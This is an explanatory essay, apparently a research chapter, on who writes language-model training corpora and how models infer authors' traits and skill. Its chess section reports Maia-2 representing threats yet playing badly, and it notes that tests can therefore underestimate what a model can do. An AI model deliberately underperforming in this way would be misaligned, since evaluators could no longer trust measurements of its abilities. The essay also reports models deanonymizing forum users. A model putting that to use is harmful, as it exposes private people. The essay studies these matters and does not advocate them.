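A page's web address gives some idea of where the page comes from. In Common Crawl's statistics for 2026, 29.7% of pages have addresses with a European ending such as .de or .fr, 8.9% have an Asian one and 0.6% an African one. Only 1.6% have a North American ending, which understates the region's share because American sites mostly use endings like .com. The 45% of pages with .com or .net addresses could come from anywhere.

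Dodge and colleagues located the servers for a sample of 175,000 web addresses from C4 and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 US pages, there were 34 from India, one from the Philippines, 0.6 from Pakistan and 0.3 from Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. However, a server's location is a poor guide to where the author lives, since a newspaper in Lagos can rent a server in Virginia.

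What people write about themselves is better evidence than server data. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from 24 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2020 and 2023. They used software to find place names on these pages and labelled each site with the country it mentioned most. They could label 63% of the sites, and a manual check suggested about 91% of the labels were right. Most labelled sites belonged to the United States or the United Kingdom, but India came third, ahead of Canada and Australia. So the server data probably understates how much Indians contribute to the English web.

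Lucy and colleagues also found that three quarters of the websites belonged to organisations rather than individuals. An organisation's page, like an encyclopedia article with many editors, often has no single author for a model to imitate.

Google's patent site contributes more tokens to C4 than any other website, though most people don't visit it, and a second patent site is in the top ten. Wikipedia, news organisations such as the *New York Times* and *Al Jazeera*, and scientific publishers also rank high. American military sites supply 34 million tokens, which is only 0.02% of the corpus.

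Governments also contribute to training corpora through state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open corpus made from Common Crawl, for articles from state media outlets. In crawls from 2013 to 2015 and from 2019 and 2020, these outlets supplied between 0.2% and 0.5% of the English pages, or roughly 400,000 to a million pages per crawl. The paper classifies state media as independent or controlled. Controlled outlets supplied 27% to 45% of the state media pages in the earlier crawls and 58% to 69% in the later ones. Controlled outlets make up a small share of the corpus, but they could supply much of the training text on topics that few others cover in English, such as the domestic politics of a small country.

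Developers can now adjust the mix of topics directly. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is an open corpus of 24 trillion tokens in which a small language model has labelled every document by topic, format, complexity and quality, so a developer can select the medical or mathematical pages with a simple query. *Organize the Web* (2025) also sorts pages by topic and format, then picks the proportions that should do best on two standard tests: MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the ending that best fits a short passage. Models trained on the new mix averaged 54.6% over nine tests, compared with 51.6% for the original mix. When developers choose a mix this way, the weight given to a historian's or a recipe writer's pages depends on whether those pages improve a model's test scores.

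### What is known about the writers

Most studies of corpora don't look at the writers, because web pages rarely include usable information about who wrote them. Lucy and colleagues got around this by training a program to find the roles people use to describe themselves, in phrases such as "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". It found at least one role on 78% of individuals' "about" pages, or roughly two million sites.

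About 1.1 million of these sites named a role in arts, design, entertainment, sports or media. Production jobs such as maker or mechanic came next with 620,000, followed by community and social services with 452,000, computing and mathematics with 365,000, and education with 308,000. These groups overlap, since pages that named any roles named 5.5 on average. The figures cover only people who introduce themselves on a website they run, which a photographer needs to find clients but a warehouse worker usually doesn't need. They exclude people who only post on forums.

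The available surveys of other groups are now old. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors had a persistent gender imbalance, that few came from rural areas, and that a relatively small number of people wrote most of the content. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% who called themselves conservative. In 2018, members of racial minorities made up 17% of American newsroom staff but 37% of the country's population. Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that open-source developers have used for training, contains work by mostly American and British authors, many of whom write romance, mystery or children's books.

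Reddit's users, many of them young men in 2016, influenced OpenWebText mainly by choosing which articles to link to. Most of those articles came from news sites, so journalists wrote much of the text. A skew in either group doesn't necessarily carry over directly into the opinions a model expresses, which post-training also changes.

Corpora also favour people who wrote recently. Dodge and colleagues looked up a million addresses from C4 in the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, to see when each was first recorded. The Archive had records for only about 65% of them, from which they estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. Some of the text is older than this suggests, because the Archive sometimes first records a page long after its publication.

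### How filters choose among writers

Many developers use a quality filter, a program that scores how much a page resembles text they consider good. GPT-3's filter was trained to distinguish three reference collections (books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit) from random Common Crawl pages, based only on which words and short phrases appeared. Pages with higher scores were more likely to be included in the corpus.

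Gururangan and colleagues wanted to know whose writing such a filter keeps. Most authors on the web are anonymous, so the researchers used American high school newspapers, which cover similar topics and can be matched with census data by school location. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools and rebuilt OpenAI's filter from its published description. The rebuilt filter gave each article a score between 0 and 1, which estimated the probability that the article was high quality.

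Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher average scores. With the other factors held constant, the score was one point higher (on a scale of 100) for every 14 percentage points more urban population, every 17 points more adults with degrees, or every doubling of home values. These effects are modest individually, but combined, by the study's coefficients, a school in a fully urban area where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural area where 15% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

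However, these factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic made a much bigger difference in a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than ones about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison between schools didn't control for topic, so part of the gap may come from students in rich cities writing more about national politics. But the cause hardly matters for the make-up of a corpus, since the rural students' articles are less likely to be included either way.

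The filter mostly measured how closely a text resembled its reference collections. Gururangan and colleagues tested whether it just picked better writing, which better-funded schools might produce more of, by comparing its scores with other measures of quality. They found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. Among essays from an English exam for foreign learners, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the essay's grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

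Lucy and colleagues compared ten filters, including quality filters and programs that detect English, on the websites in their collection. In one simulation, they kept only the tenth of pages that scored highest on a filter like GPT-3's, which retained 38% of the pages on news correspondents' sites and 37% of those on game developers' sites. In another, they removed the lowest-scoring tenth, which eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages. A filter based on pages that Wikipedia cites as references removed 25% of quilters' pages.

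Lucy's team found that filters rated individuals above organisations, although they had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. A set of simple rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', partly because companies have many short pages that list products. People in more prestigious occupations got slightly higher scores from the quality filters, but a country's wealth had no significant effect.

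Programs that detect English remove some people's English writing more often than others'. One such program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as a page from a site in Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, as a Taiwanese company might do for its customers. On others, the program mistook product names or local place names for a foreign language.

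Lists of forbidden words are crude filters. C4's list was meant to remove obscene and hateful pages, but only 31% of the pages it removed fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science or law. Dodge and colleagues read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

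The list also removed 8% of the corpus's pages but 21% of its tokens, cutting it from 395 million pages to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. One bad word is enough to remove a page, and a long page is more likely to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues checked which dialects the list removed, using a program trained on 60 million tweets to recognize words typical of areas with different ethnic groups. The list removed 42% of the pages the program classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. These labels are based on word choice and don't identify who wrote a page. After filtering, only 0.07% of C4 was in African American English. The removal rate implies that the share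 was just 0.1% before the list was applied, so most of the scarcity comes from who publishes web pages, from the other filters, or from the program missing dialect in text unlike tweets.

### Text without an ordinary author

Some text in a corpus has no author in the usual sense. Templates are the most common example. A lawyer writes a privacy policy, and thousands of websites copy it with only the company's name changed. If every copy stayed in the corpus, her policy could take up more of it than a novelist's life's work. Developers therefore try to delete duplicates, but near-copies are harder to catch. C4's rule of keeping only lines that end in punctuation mainly removes menus, buttons and other fragments that a site's software adds to every page.

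Online shops generate many pages from databases. Filters remove these pages more often than most others. The Gopher rules removed 40% of pages from a group of sites made up mostly of online stores, compared with 19% of pages about law. Spam is harder to filter because spammers often want it to pass for ordinary writing. A filter like GPT-3's couldn't distinguish reliable from unreliable news, so it would probably also let through spam written like a news article.

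Google's patent site uses software to translate foreign patents into English, so a Japanese inventor decides what the text means and a program chooses the English words. More than 10% of the patents in C4 come from offices that require a language other than English, but the machine-translated share may be smaller because applicants can often submit their own translations. Some older patents were scanned first, and the scanning software introduced misspellings and dropped words. A model trained on these pages has to predict translation and scanning errors along with the inventor's meaning.

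Language models write a growing share of the text on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that in August 2026, text written or edited by AI was 12.7 percentage points more common on English-only pages than on bilingual ones.

### Corpora that outsiders can't inspect

These numbers all come from Common Crawl, open corpora or rebuilt filters, because leading developers do not publish their training corpora. OpenAI never identified the source of GPT-3's books, and Lucy and colleagues found that developers sometimes described their filters too vaguely for others to reproduce them. The big commercial models probably share the general skew towards English and towards institutions, since their developers draw on the same web. But outsiders cannot check how far developers have corrected this skew, or how much text they have added from licensed books, private archives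 and their own users.

Even full access to a corpus would leave many authors unidentified. Blogging services rank highest in Hugging Face (2026)'s count of domains in Common Crawl's April 2026 crawl because all the blogs on a service share one domain. One such entry can represent millions of people or a few thousand prolific ones. An outsider who knew that a corpus included Wikipedia also wouldn't know whether the model was trained on it once or ten times, and ten passes would give its editors almost ten times as much weight as one.

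## Does a model work out who is writing?

The people whose writing makes up a corpus differ in what they know and believe, and most texts contain clues about what kind of person is writing. A doctor is more likely than a patient to call a heart attack a "myocardial infarction" and to describe the right treatment a few lines later. A model could therefore use the term to predict the treatment better. Using the text so far to estimate what kind of writer produced it is called author inference.

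### Why training rewards author inference

If a corpus has several types of author, the best possible prediction of the next token $x$ is a weighted average of what each type would write:

$$P(x \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid \text{text so far})\; P(x \mid \text{text so far},\, a)$$

Here $a$ runs over the author types. The first factor is the probability that the writer belongs to type $a$, given the text so far, and the second is the probability that such a writer would continue with $x$. By Bayes' theorem, the first factor equals type $a$'s share of the writers times how often that type produces the text so far, divided by the sum of this product over all types.

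Suppose 10% of the people who write about a certain disease are experts, and everyone writes the same amount. A technical term appears in the openings of 20% of experts and 1% of the others. Once the term has appeared, the probability that the writer is an expert rises from 10% to about 69%:

$$P(\text{expert} \mid \text{term}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.020}{0.029} \approx 0.69$$

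In other words, of 1,000 writers, 20 experts and 9 others use the term.

Suppose the text then names the cause of the disease, and that 90% of experts write "virus" and 10% "bacteria", while 30% of the others write "virus". Without the term, the best prediction gives "virus" a probability of 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 36%. With the term, the probability rises to 0.69 × 0.90 + 0.31 × 0.30, or 71%, if the term gives no further information about the answer once the writer's type is known. The table shows the average log loss on this word, over texts that contain the term, for three ways of handling the term.

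| What the model does with the term | Probability on "virus" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 36% | 0.857 |
| Weighs it correctly | 71% | 0.599 |
| Treats the writer as certainly an expert | 90% | 0.734 |

So training rewards a model for using the clue, but penalises it for being more confident than the clue justifies. A second term that is equally strong evidence of expertise would raise the probability that the writer is an expert to 98%, provided that within each type of writer, those who use the first term are no more likely than others to use the second.

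Authors differ enough that knowing who is writing can help a model predict the text. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 model on the works of each of eight authors and measured its loss on text it hadn't seen. The loss was consistently lower when the model and the text came from the same author, which was enough to identify all eight authors correctly. The method still picked up differences between authors when the text was reduced to only content words or only function words such as "the" and "of", but it struggled when the text was reduced to parts of speech. An ordinary language model doesn't have a separate copy for each author, so it can only achieve this lower loss by recognising the author's habits from the text.

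The formula holds for any division of writers into types, even a useless one such as left- and right-handers, so it doesn't show which types, if any, a network represents. A network could learn directly that "infarction" makes certain drug names more likely, without representing a doctor. But there are thousands of possible clues, each relevant to thousands of later words, so a network would plausibly do better to combine the clues into a summary of the writer and predict from that.

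### Andreas's encyclopedia

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas tested the idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) with an invented encyclopedia that has three kinds of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, such as "cats are mammals", and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, who lists ten statements they believe.

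Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small language model on them without labeling who wrote each one. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a summary of what it has read, called the hidden state.

When Andreas sampled new articles from the model, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, while the remaining 36% could only have come from an O-type author. These shares are close to the real proportions of a third each, and far from what a model would produce if it had only learned how common each statement is. If the two sets of beliefs are the same size and don't overlap, half of all the statements in the encyclopedia come from set A, so ten statements drawn independently would all come from A only about once in 1,000 attempts.

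Andreas next tested whether the hidden state contained the author's type. He trained a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, to predict the type after the fifth token. It was right for 98% of new articles. If each token is one statement, and the sets are again equal and separate, this is about as good as any reader could do, because one O-type author in 16 begins with five statements from the same set and can't yet be told apart from an A-type or B-type author.

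Finally, he steered the model by starting it from the average hidden state of A-type articles. It then produced A-type statements 89% of the time and O-type output otherwise, although nobody had trained it to respond to this kind of steering.

The experiment illustrates two claims Andreas makes about real language models. The first is that when predicting the next word, they sometimes infer partial and approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author and of other people mentioned in the text. The second is that these representations affect what the model then predicts, much as an author's state of mind affects what they write.

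Andreas attributes beliefs only to the individual authors that a model represents in a particular context, not to the model itself. One sampled article may contradict the next, so no single set of beliefs fits the model as a whole. Likewise, it would be odd to call the 80/20 split in the Canberra example the model's own opinion. But if the capital comes up again later in the same document, a good model should repeat its first answer, because that answer showed which kind of writer the model was continuing.

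Another difference is that a human author has beliefs before starting to write, whereas a model starts sampling without committing to any author. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the model happens to sample "sentient" next, it has to continue as somebody who believes that rutabagas are sentient, so a random draw has in effect determined which author it imitates.

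This world is much simpler than a real corpus because it has only three types of author, whose beliefs determine everything they write. What real people write also depends on their topic, genre, mood and readers, and inferring these may help a model predict text more than inferring anything lasting about the person.

### Reviews, posts and interviews

Product reviews are a natural case that resembles the encyclopedia, since reviewers disagree with each other but each review usually expresses one attitude. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews one byte at a time (in English, usually one character). The model never saw the star ratings, yet one of the 4,096 numbers in its internal state tracked whether a review was positive or negative. This number, which became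 known as the sentiment neuron, was enough to classify 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 numbers.

The researchers could also control the model's output by holding the neuron at a high or low value. The high setting produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and the low one mostly complaints, though one of these began "Great little item." The neuron therefore affected what the model wrote, as Andreas's second claim requires. But a writer's opinion of one product is a small fact about them. The neuron also rose and fell within a review as the tone changed, so it may have represented the mood of the passage rather than the writer's attitude, though the two are nearly the same in a short review.

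Later models can infer much more about people from what they write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and had them infer eight attributes, including age, sex, income, occupation and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complained about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Anonymisation software didn't prevent such inferences, because it left regional phrases and other subtle clues in place.

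The researchers determined the right answers for this test by reading the profiles themselves and sometimes searching the web. The 85% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, and only on attributes those readers could identify. The researchers also rated about three quarters of the labels at the two easiest of five difficulty levels.

Models can now sometimes name a person from their attributes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25. The researchers also tried to identify 33 scientists from a set of partly redacted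 interviews that Anthropic had published. The model identified nine, according to the researchers' own manual check, which they describe as uncertain.

The researchers point out that these Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people who write under a pseudonym. The model also identified them by using a search engine along with facts such as their employers and interests. This is strong evidence of what models can find out about an author, but weak evidence that they recognise authors as part of ordinary prediction.

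### Knowing the author when asked, and using it unasked

Answering a question about an author and predicting the author's next word are separate abilities. A model might correctly say that a writer is from Melbourne but not use this when continuing the writer's post, or it might adjust its predictions to a writer's habits without being able to describe them. The pretraining loss depends only on the predictions, so author inference in pretraining means adjusting predictions to the author, whether or not the model can describe them. Models that answer questions well have usually also had post-training, which can teach them to state what a base model would leave implicit.

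One way to study silent use, without asking the model who wrote anything, is to test whether text by an author makes other text by the same author more probable. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite two texts in a neutral style. They then gave a language model the neutral version of the first text, the original of the first text, and the neutral version of the second, in that order, and measured the probability the model assigned to the original of the second. If the same person wrote both texts, the first pair shows how that person turns plain content into their own words, which should help the model predict the second original.

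On eleven sets of fan fiction and forum posts, the silent method had an average F1 score of 74.9% at deciding whether two texts had the same author. (F1 combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches that are found.) Two methods that asked a model of the same size for its judgement scored 57.3% and 30.1%. The silent method did better partly because it had 2,000 labelled examples for setting its threshold and comparison texts from the same collection. Those advantages don't explain why its score rose with the size of the model, from 67.4% with 1 billion parameters to 71.9% with 8 billion and 74.9% with 24 billion.

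Topic is a harder problem for this kind of evidence because people tend to write about the same things repeatedly, so a model may seem to recognise an author when it has only recognised a subject. On Reddit posts from one year, the best version of the method scored 84.4% on the easiest set but 68.7% on the hardest, where topic helped much less. The method still seems to recognise style to some extent, though Miralles-González and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether style and content can be fully separated.

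Even perfect recognition of style would not account for the encyclopedia example. A model can continue a writer's habit of leaving out commas without inferring anything else about the writer. Author inference in the full sense requires using one trait to infer another, as when a technical term changes the model's prediction about the cause of a disease. If the model also infers skill, a clumsy opening should lead to a worse continuation.

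Even if a classifier can identify the type of author from a network's hidden state, the network may not have worked out who is writing. To predict text, a network has to keep track of the words it has read, and those words often reveal the author. The classifier may therefore be inferring the author's type from the network's record of those words, while the network itself never uses the author's type.

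Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and observing the output. Andreas's steering and the fixed sentiment neuron are both such tests. Andreas also describes a 2021 study by Li and colleagues of models that had read simple laboratory instructions. After the researchers edited a model's representation of a full beaker to show it as empty, the model never gave an instruction to pour out that beaker. The study concerns an object in the text rather than the text's author, but it is a precise demonstration that a model used the representation the researchers had found.

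Such interventions show that a representation can control the output. The extent of its influence in normal operation is less certain, because researchers often set it to values it rarely takes on its own, as when they hold the sentiment neuron at its extreme for an entire review. A more direct test would remove only the information about the author and measure how much the loss on ordinary text increases.

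### Do real models update as the formula says?

Theory shows that a model could perform this kind of inference under suitable conditions. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) studies how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. It assumes that a hidden "concept" governs each training document, and that the corpus is a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes whose state is not visible. A good predictor of such a corpus learns from the examples by inferring the concept behind them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that this is not a theorem about natural-language prompts in general. It also cites experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra in which small transformers, the kind of network modern language models use, came close to the exact Bayesian answer on controlled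 tasks.

The hidden variable in these theories can be a scene instead of an author. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) assume that each document has its own hidden context, such as friends meeting in a bar, which makes "beer" more likely than "three course menu". They prove that a transformer can estimate this context from the document's own tokens, and they bound the resulting error. Their model of language is meant for mathematical analysis, not for generating realistic text, but it shows how inferring a scene could give a network the same kind of advantage as inferring a writer.

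Coin flips provide a simple test for real language models because the correct Bayesian answer is easy to calculate. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave models openings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. The researchers treat this as a badly calibrated starting point, but it may be accurate for a predictor of human writing, if people mention heads more often than tails.

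Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on base models, which generally still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Listing just three actual flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, but even 100 flips didn't make them match it completely.

Gupta and colleagues then showed models 100 flips from a coin that switched halfway from 75% heads to 25%. The predictions moved in the right direction after each flip, but recent flips counted for more than old ones. The researchers fitted a factor by which a flip's weight is multiplied with each new flip. A factor of 1 would mean that old and new flips count equally. For the base model Llama 3.1 8B, the factor was 0.88, so a flip counted for only about 28% as much after ten more. For OLMoE, another base model, it was 0.33, so flips before the last two had little effect on its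 predictions.

Forgetting old evidence makes sense if the coin may change, as it did here, or if a document has several voices, as forum threads and articles with long quotations do. But in a document by one person, early clues about the writer should count as much as late ones. If a model discounted the technical term in the medical example as strongly as Llama discounted a flip ten steps back, the term would raise the probability that the writer is an expert from 10% to only about 20%, instead of 69%. This calculation is only an illustration, and models may well treat clues about people differently from coin flips.

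Evidence is mixed on whether larger models update better. Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from size among models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested how evidence changes the probabilities that models assign to statements, and found that larger and more capable pretrained models followed Bayes' theorem more closely.

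Newer models can also do such calculations explicitly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments. The prompt included all the probabilities needed, and the models had to state how likely each protein was after every result. Without step-by-step reasoning, the better models often picked out the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, their answers on the simple version were almost exactly right.

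This result applies to beliefs a model states when asked. For pretraining, the condition without reasoning is the closer comparison, because a model predicts each token without first writing out any calculations. Filbry and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a model's predictions depend on the order of the evidence and its position in the prompt, even where neither should matter under Bayes' theorem. Real models adjust to evidence in roughly the right direction but often by the wrong amount, so the formula is best read as a description of the ideal.

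### Contradictions within a document

If a model inferred the author well and kept track of the result, each text sampled from it should read like the work of one person. Andreas begins his paper with a sample that no author with a coherent memory would write. He gave a 2022 version of GPT-3 a sentence in which the narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. The model repeated the sentence, then added that the narrator's mother had always made it for them when they were a child.

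Andreas suggests several causes for such errors. Training gives the model no direct information about what authors believe or want, so it may learn to represent them poorly. The models of the time could read only a few thousand tokens at once, too few to specify everything a person believes. Later models can read far more. The networks also perform a fixed amount of computation for each token, but working out what someone with certain goals would say next can require a long search.

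But a contradiction isn't always a sign of failure. A third of the authors in Andreas's encyclopedia believe contradictory things, so a good model of it has to write contradictory articles about a third of the time. People on the web contradict themselves too, and pages with several authors do so even when each author is consistent. Contradictions count against a model when they are more frequent than in comparable human documents, or when they are of a kind that people don't write. The grilled cheese sample is a clear example of a contradiction that people don't write.

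Andreas claims only that models *sometimes* infer *partial* representations of authors, so no single contradiction can refute him. Finding the source of an error is more informative. The model may have failed to infer what the narrator had experienced, or it may have represented this correctly but failed to use it. A classifier like the one in the encyclopedia experiment could help distinguish these cases. If it could still read the narrator's history correctly just before the contradiction, the second explanation is right.

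## Does the quality of the output follow the quality of the prompt?

A model could infer a writer's skill, among other traits, from the text so far. If it continues text in the manner of the likely author, it should write worse after a bad start than after a good one, even if it could do better. Training would reward this. If half of the programmers who begin a file carelessly go on to make a certain mistake, the best prediction gives that mistake a probability of 50%, even if the model is capable of avoiding it.

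A model may produce bad output after a bad prompt because it inferred a bad author, because it copied an error it had just read, or because the bad start made the task harder. Chess makes it easier to tell these explanations apart, because ratings measure the players' skill and software can judge every move.

### A chess model's estimate of the players

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on the records of 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. The models read records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time and learned to predict the next character. They received neither the rules nor the players' ratings. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, with a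 draw counting as half a win.

To test whether the model estimated players' skill, Karvonen trained a probe, a simple classifier like the one in Andreas's encyclopedia experiment, on the model's internal state in the middle of games. The probe distinguished players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess skill) below 1550 from players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an untrained network with random parameters was 69.3% accurate, because even an untrained network carries some information about the moves it has read. Only the 21-point difference is therefore evidence that the model learned to estimate skill.

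Karvonen then tried to change the estimate by adding a "skill" direction to the model's internal state during play, or subtracting it. This direction is the model's average internal state over 2,000 games by strong players minus its average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The table gives the larger model's score against the weakest Stockfish over 5,000 games in each condition.

| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
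|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding the skill direction barely helped in normal games, but it multiplied the score by 2.6 in games that began with random moves. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like very weak play, so the model predicts weak moves to follow. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts as low-skill. Adding the skill direction would correct the model's low estimate of the players' skill. Normal games need little correction because the average rating in the training data is 1690, higher than the model's own level. A model that predicts an average player's moves is therefore already playing about as well as it can.

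Copying probably doesn't explain this result, since random moves contain no particular mistake to repeat. Scrambled positions are also unfamiliar, which probably makes them harder to play, but adding the skill direction closed about half of the gap between random and normal starts without making the positions any more familiar. The model could therefore play these positions better than it did. Karvonen reports the best of several settings for the intervention, but the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice, because a direction derived from the probe gave almost the same score (42.2%).

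It is less certain that the direction represents an estimate of the players' skill, because it could instead represent the quality of moves in general. The drop after subtracting skill is also weaker evidence than the rise after adding it, since damaging a network in almost any way makes it play worse.

Probes predicted the players' skill most accurately at the last of the model's 16 layers, but they predicted the position of the pieces most accurately at layer 12, where they classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model works out the position and a range of possible moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it picks. If this is right, a model that plays badly may represent much more about the position than its moves suggest.

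### Playing weakly and being weak

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this possibility on Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves, including mistakes. Maia-2 receives the players' ratings along with the position, so it doesn't have to infer how good they are, and the researchers could change the rating while keeping everything else the same. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious blunder at the lowest rating but the best move at higher ones.

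Suppose the blunder leaves a bishop open to capture. At a low rating, the network might fail to represent the threat, or it might represent it and still predict a move that ignores it. Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and a typical probe's accuracy varied by only 0.6 percentage points across ratings. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others.

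The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final internal state into probabilities for moves. This layer can use only what the rest of the network has already computed. In a second experiment, they left the network's parameters unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The table shows how often the network chose the best move on positions it hadn't seen in training.

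| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised accuracy at the lowest ratings to only 16.3%. An output layer trained only on internal states from the highest rating reached 80.0% accuracy at the lowest ratings, so the model encodes the information needed for good moves in much the same way at both.

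A human beginner who loses a bishop often hasn't seen the threat. Maia-2 represents the threat and still predicts the losing move, much as Yudkowsky's actress makes another person's errors on purpose. Its play understates its ability, at least in these positions. Jiao and colleagues note that a test can therefore underestimate what a model can do under other conditions.

The 82.8% is an average over 71 separate output layers, each trained for one concept and tested on positions where that concept matters. On positions that depended on other concepts, these layers mostly did worse than the original. So the researchers didn't find a single layer that improved Maia-2's play in general, and somebody had to know which concept was relevant before choosing a layer. The researchers used only positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, so the 14.4% doesn't describe its ordinary play. They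 also left out positions where it never finds the best move.

Maia-2's design also makes the steady probe accuracy less surprising, because the first part of the network processes the board before the rating has any effect. All 172 concepts concern the current position, so weak play could still involve having less information about plans that take several moves.

Language models usually get no explicit rating, and listing what someone needs to know to write a good essay is much harder than listing the threats on a chessboard. Jiao and colleagues say their experiments don't establish that language models use the same mechanism.

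### Code that follows buggy code

Of the texts that language models usually write, computer code is the most like chess, because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code, and compared its completions after clean prompts and after prompts with subtle bugs. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, Codex's code was less correct after the buggy prompts, and the gap grew with the size of the model. *Inverse Scaling* attributes this to unwanted imitation. In the training data, bugs are more likely to follow buggy code than clean code, so a model that predicts the data better reproduces more bugs after a buggy prompt.

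The growing gap fits this explanation but could also have another cause. If a bug in the prompt halved the success rate at every model size, a model that solved 20% of problems with clean prompts would lose 10 percentage points, and one that solved 60% would lose 30. Larger models did write more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy prompts.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found a much larger effect. They took correct solutions to short programming problems, reversed one operator (for example, changing a plus to a minus), and cut each program off somewhere after the change. CodeGen, a model with 2 billion parameters, then tried to complete each program. It passed the tests 54.9% of the time when given the original partial code, but only 3.1% of the time when given the altered version. Without any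 partial code, it passed 9.3% of the time. With real mistakes from programming contests, the pass rate fell from 37.8% to 4.3%.

The way the model failed suggests that these numbers support the prediction less strongly than they appear to. Dinh and colleagues found that in 90% of the failures they inspected, the model hadn't reacted to the bug, and its usual completions were the same as after clean code. Suppose a program should add up a list of payments, but somebody has changed the plus to a minus. The lines that would normally come next are still good code, but the program now gives the wrong total. To pass the tests, the model would have to notice the bug and work around it. So in most of these failures, the model continued like a competent programmer who hadn't noticed the error, rather than like a bad programmer.

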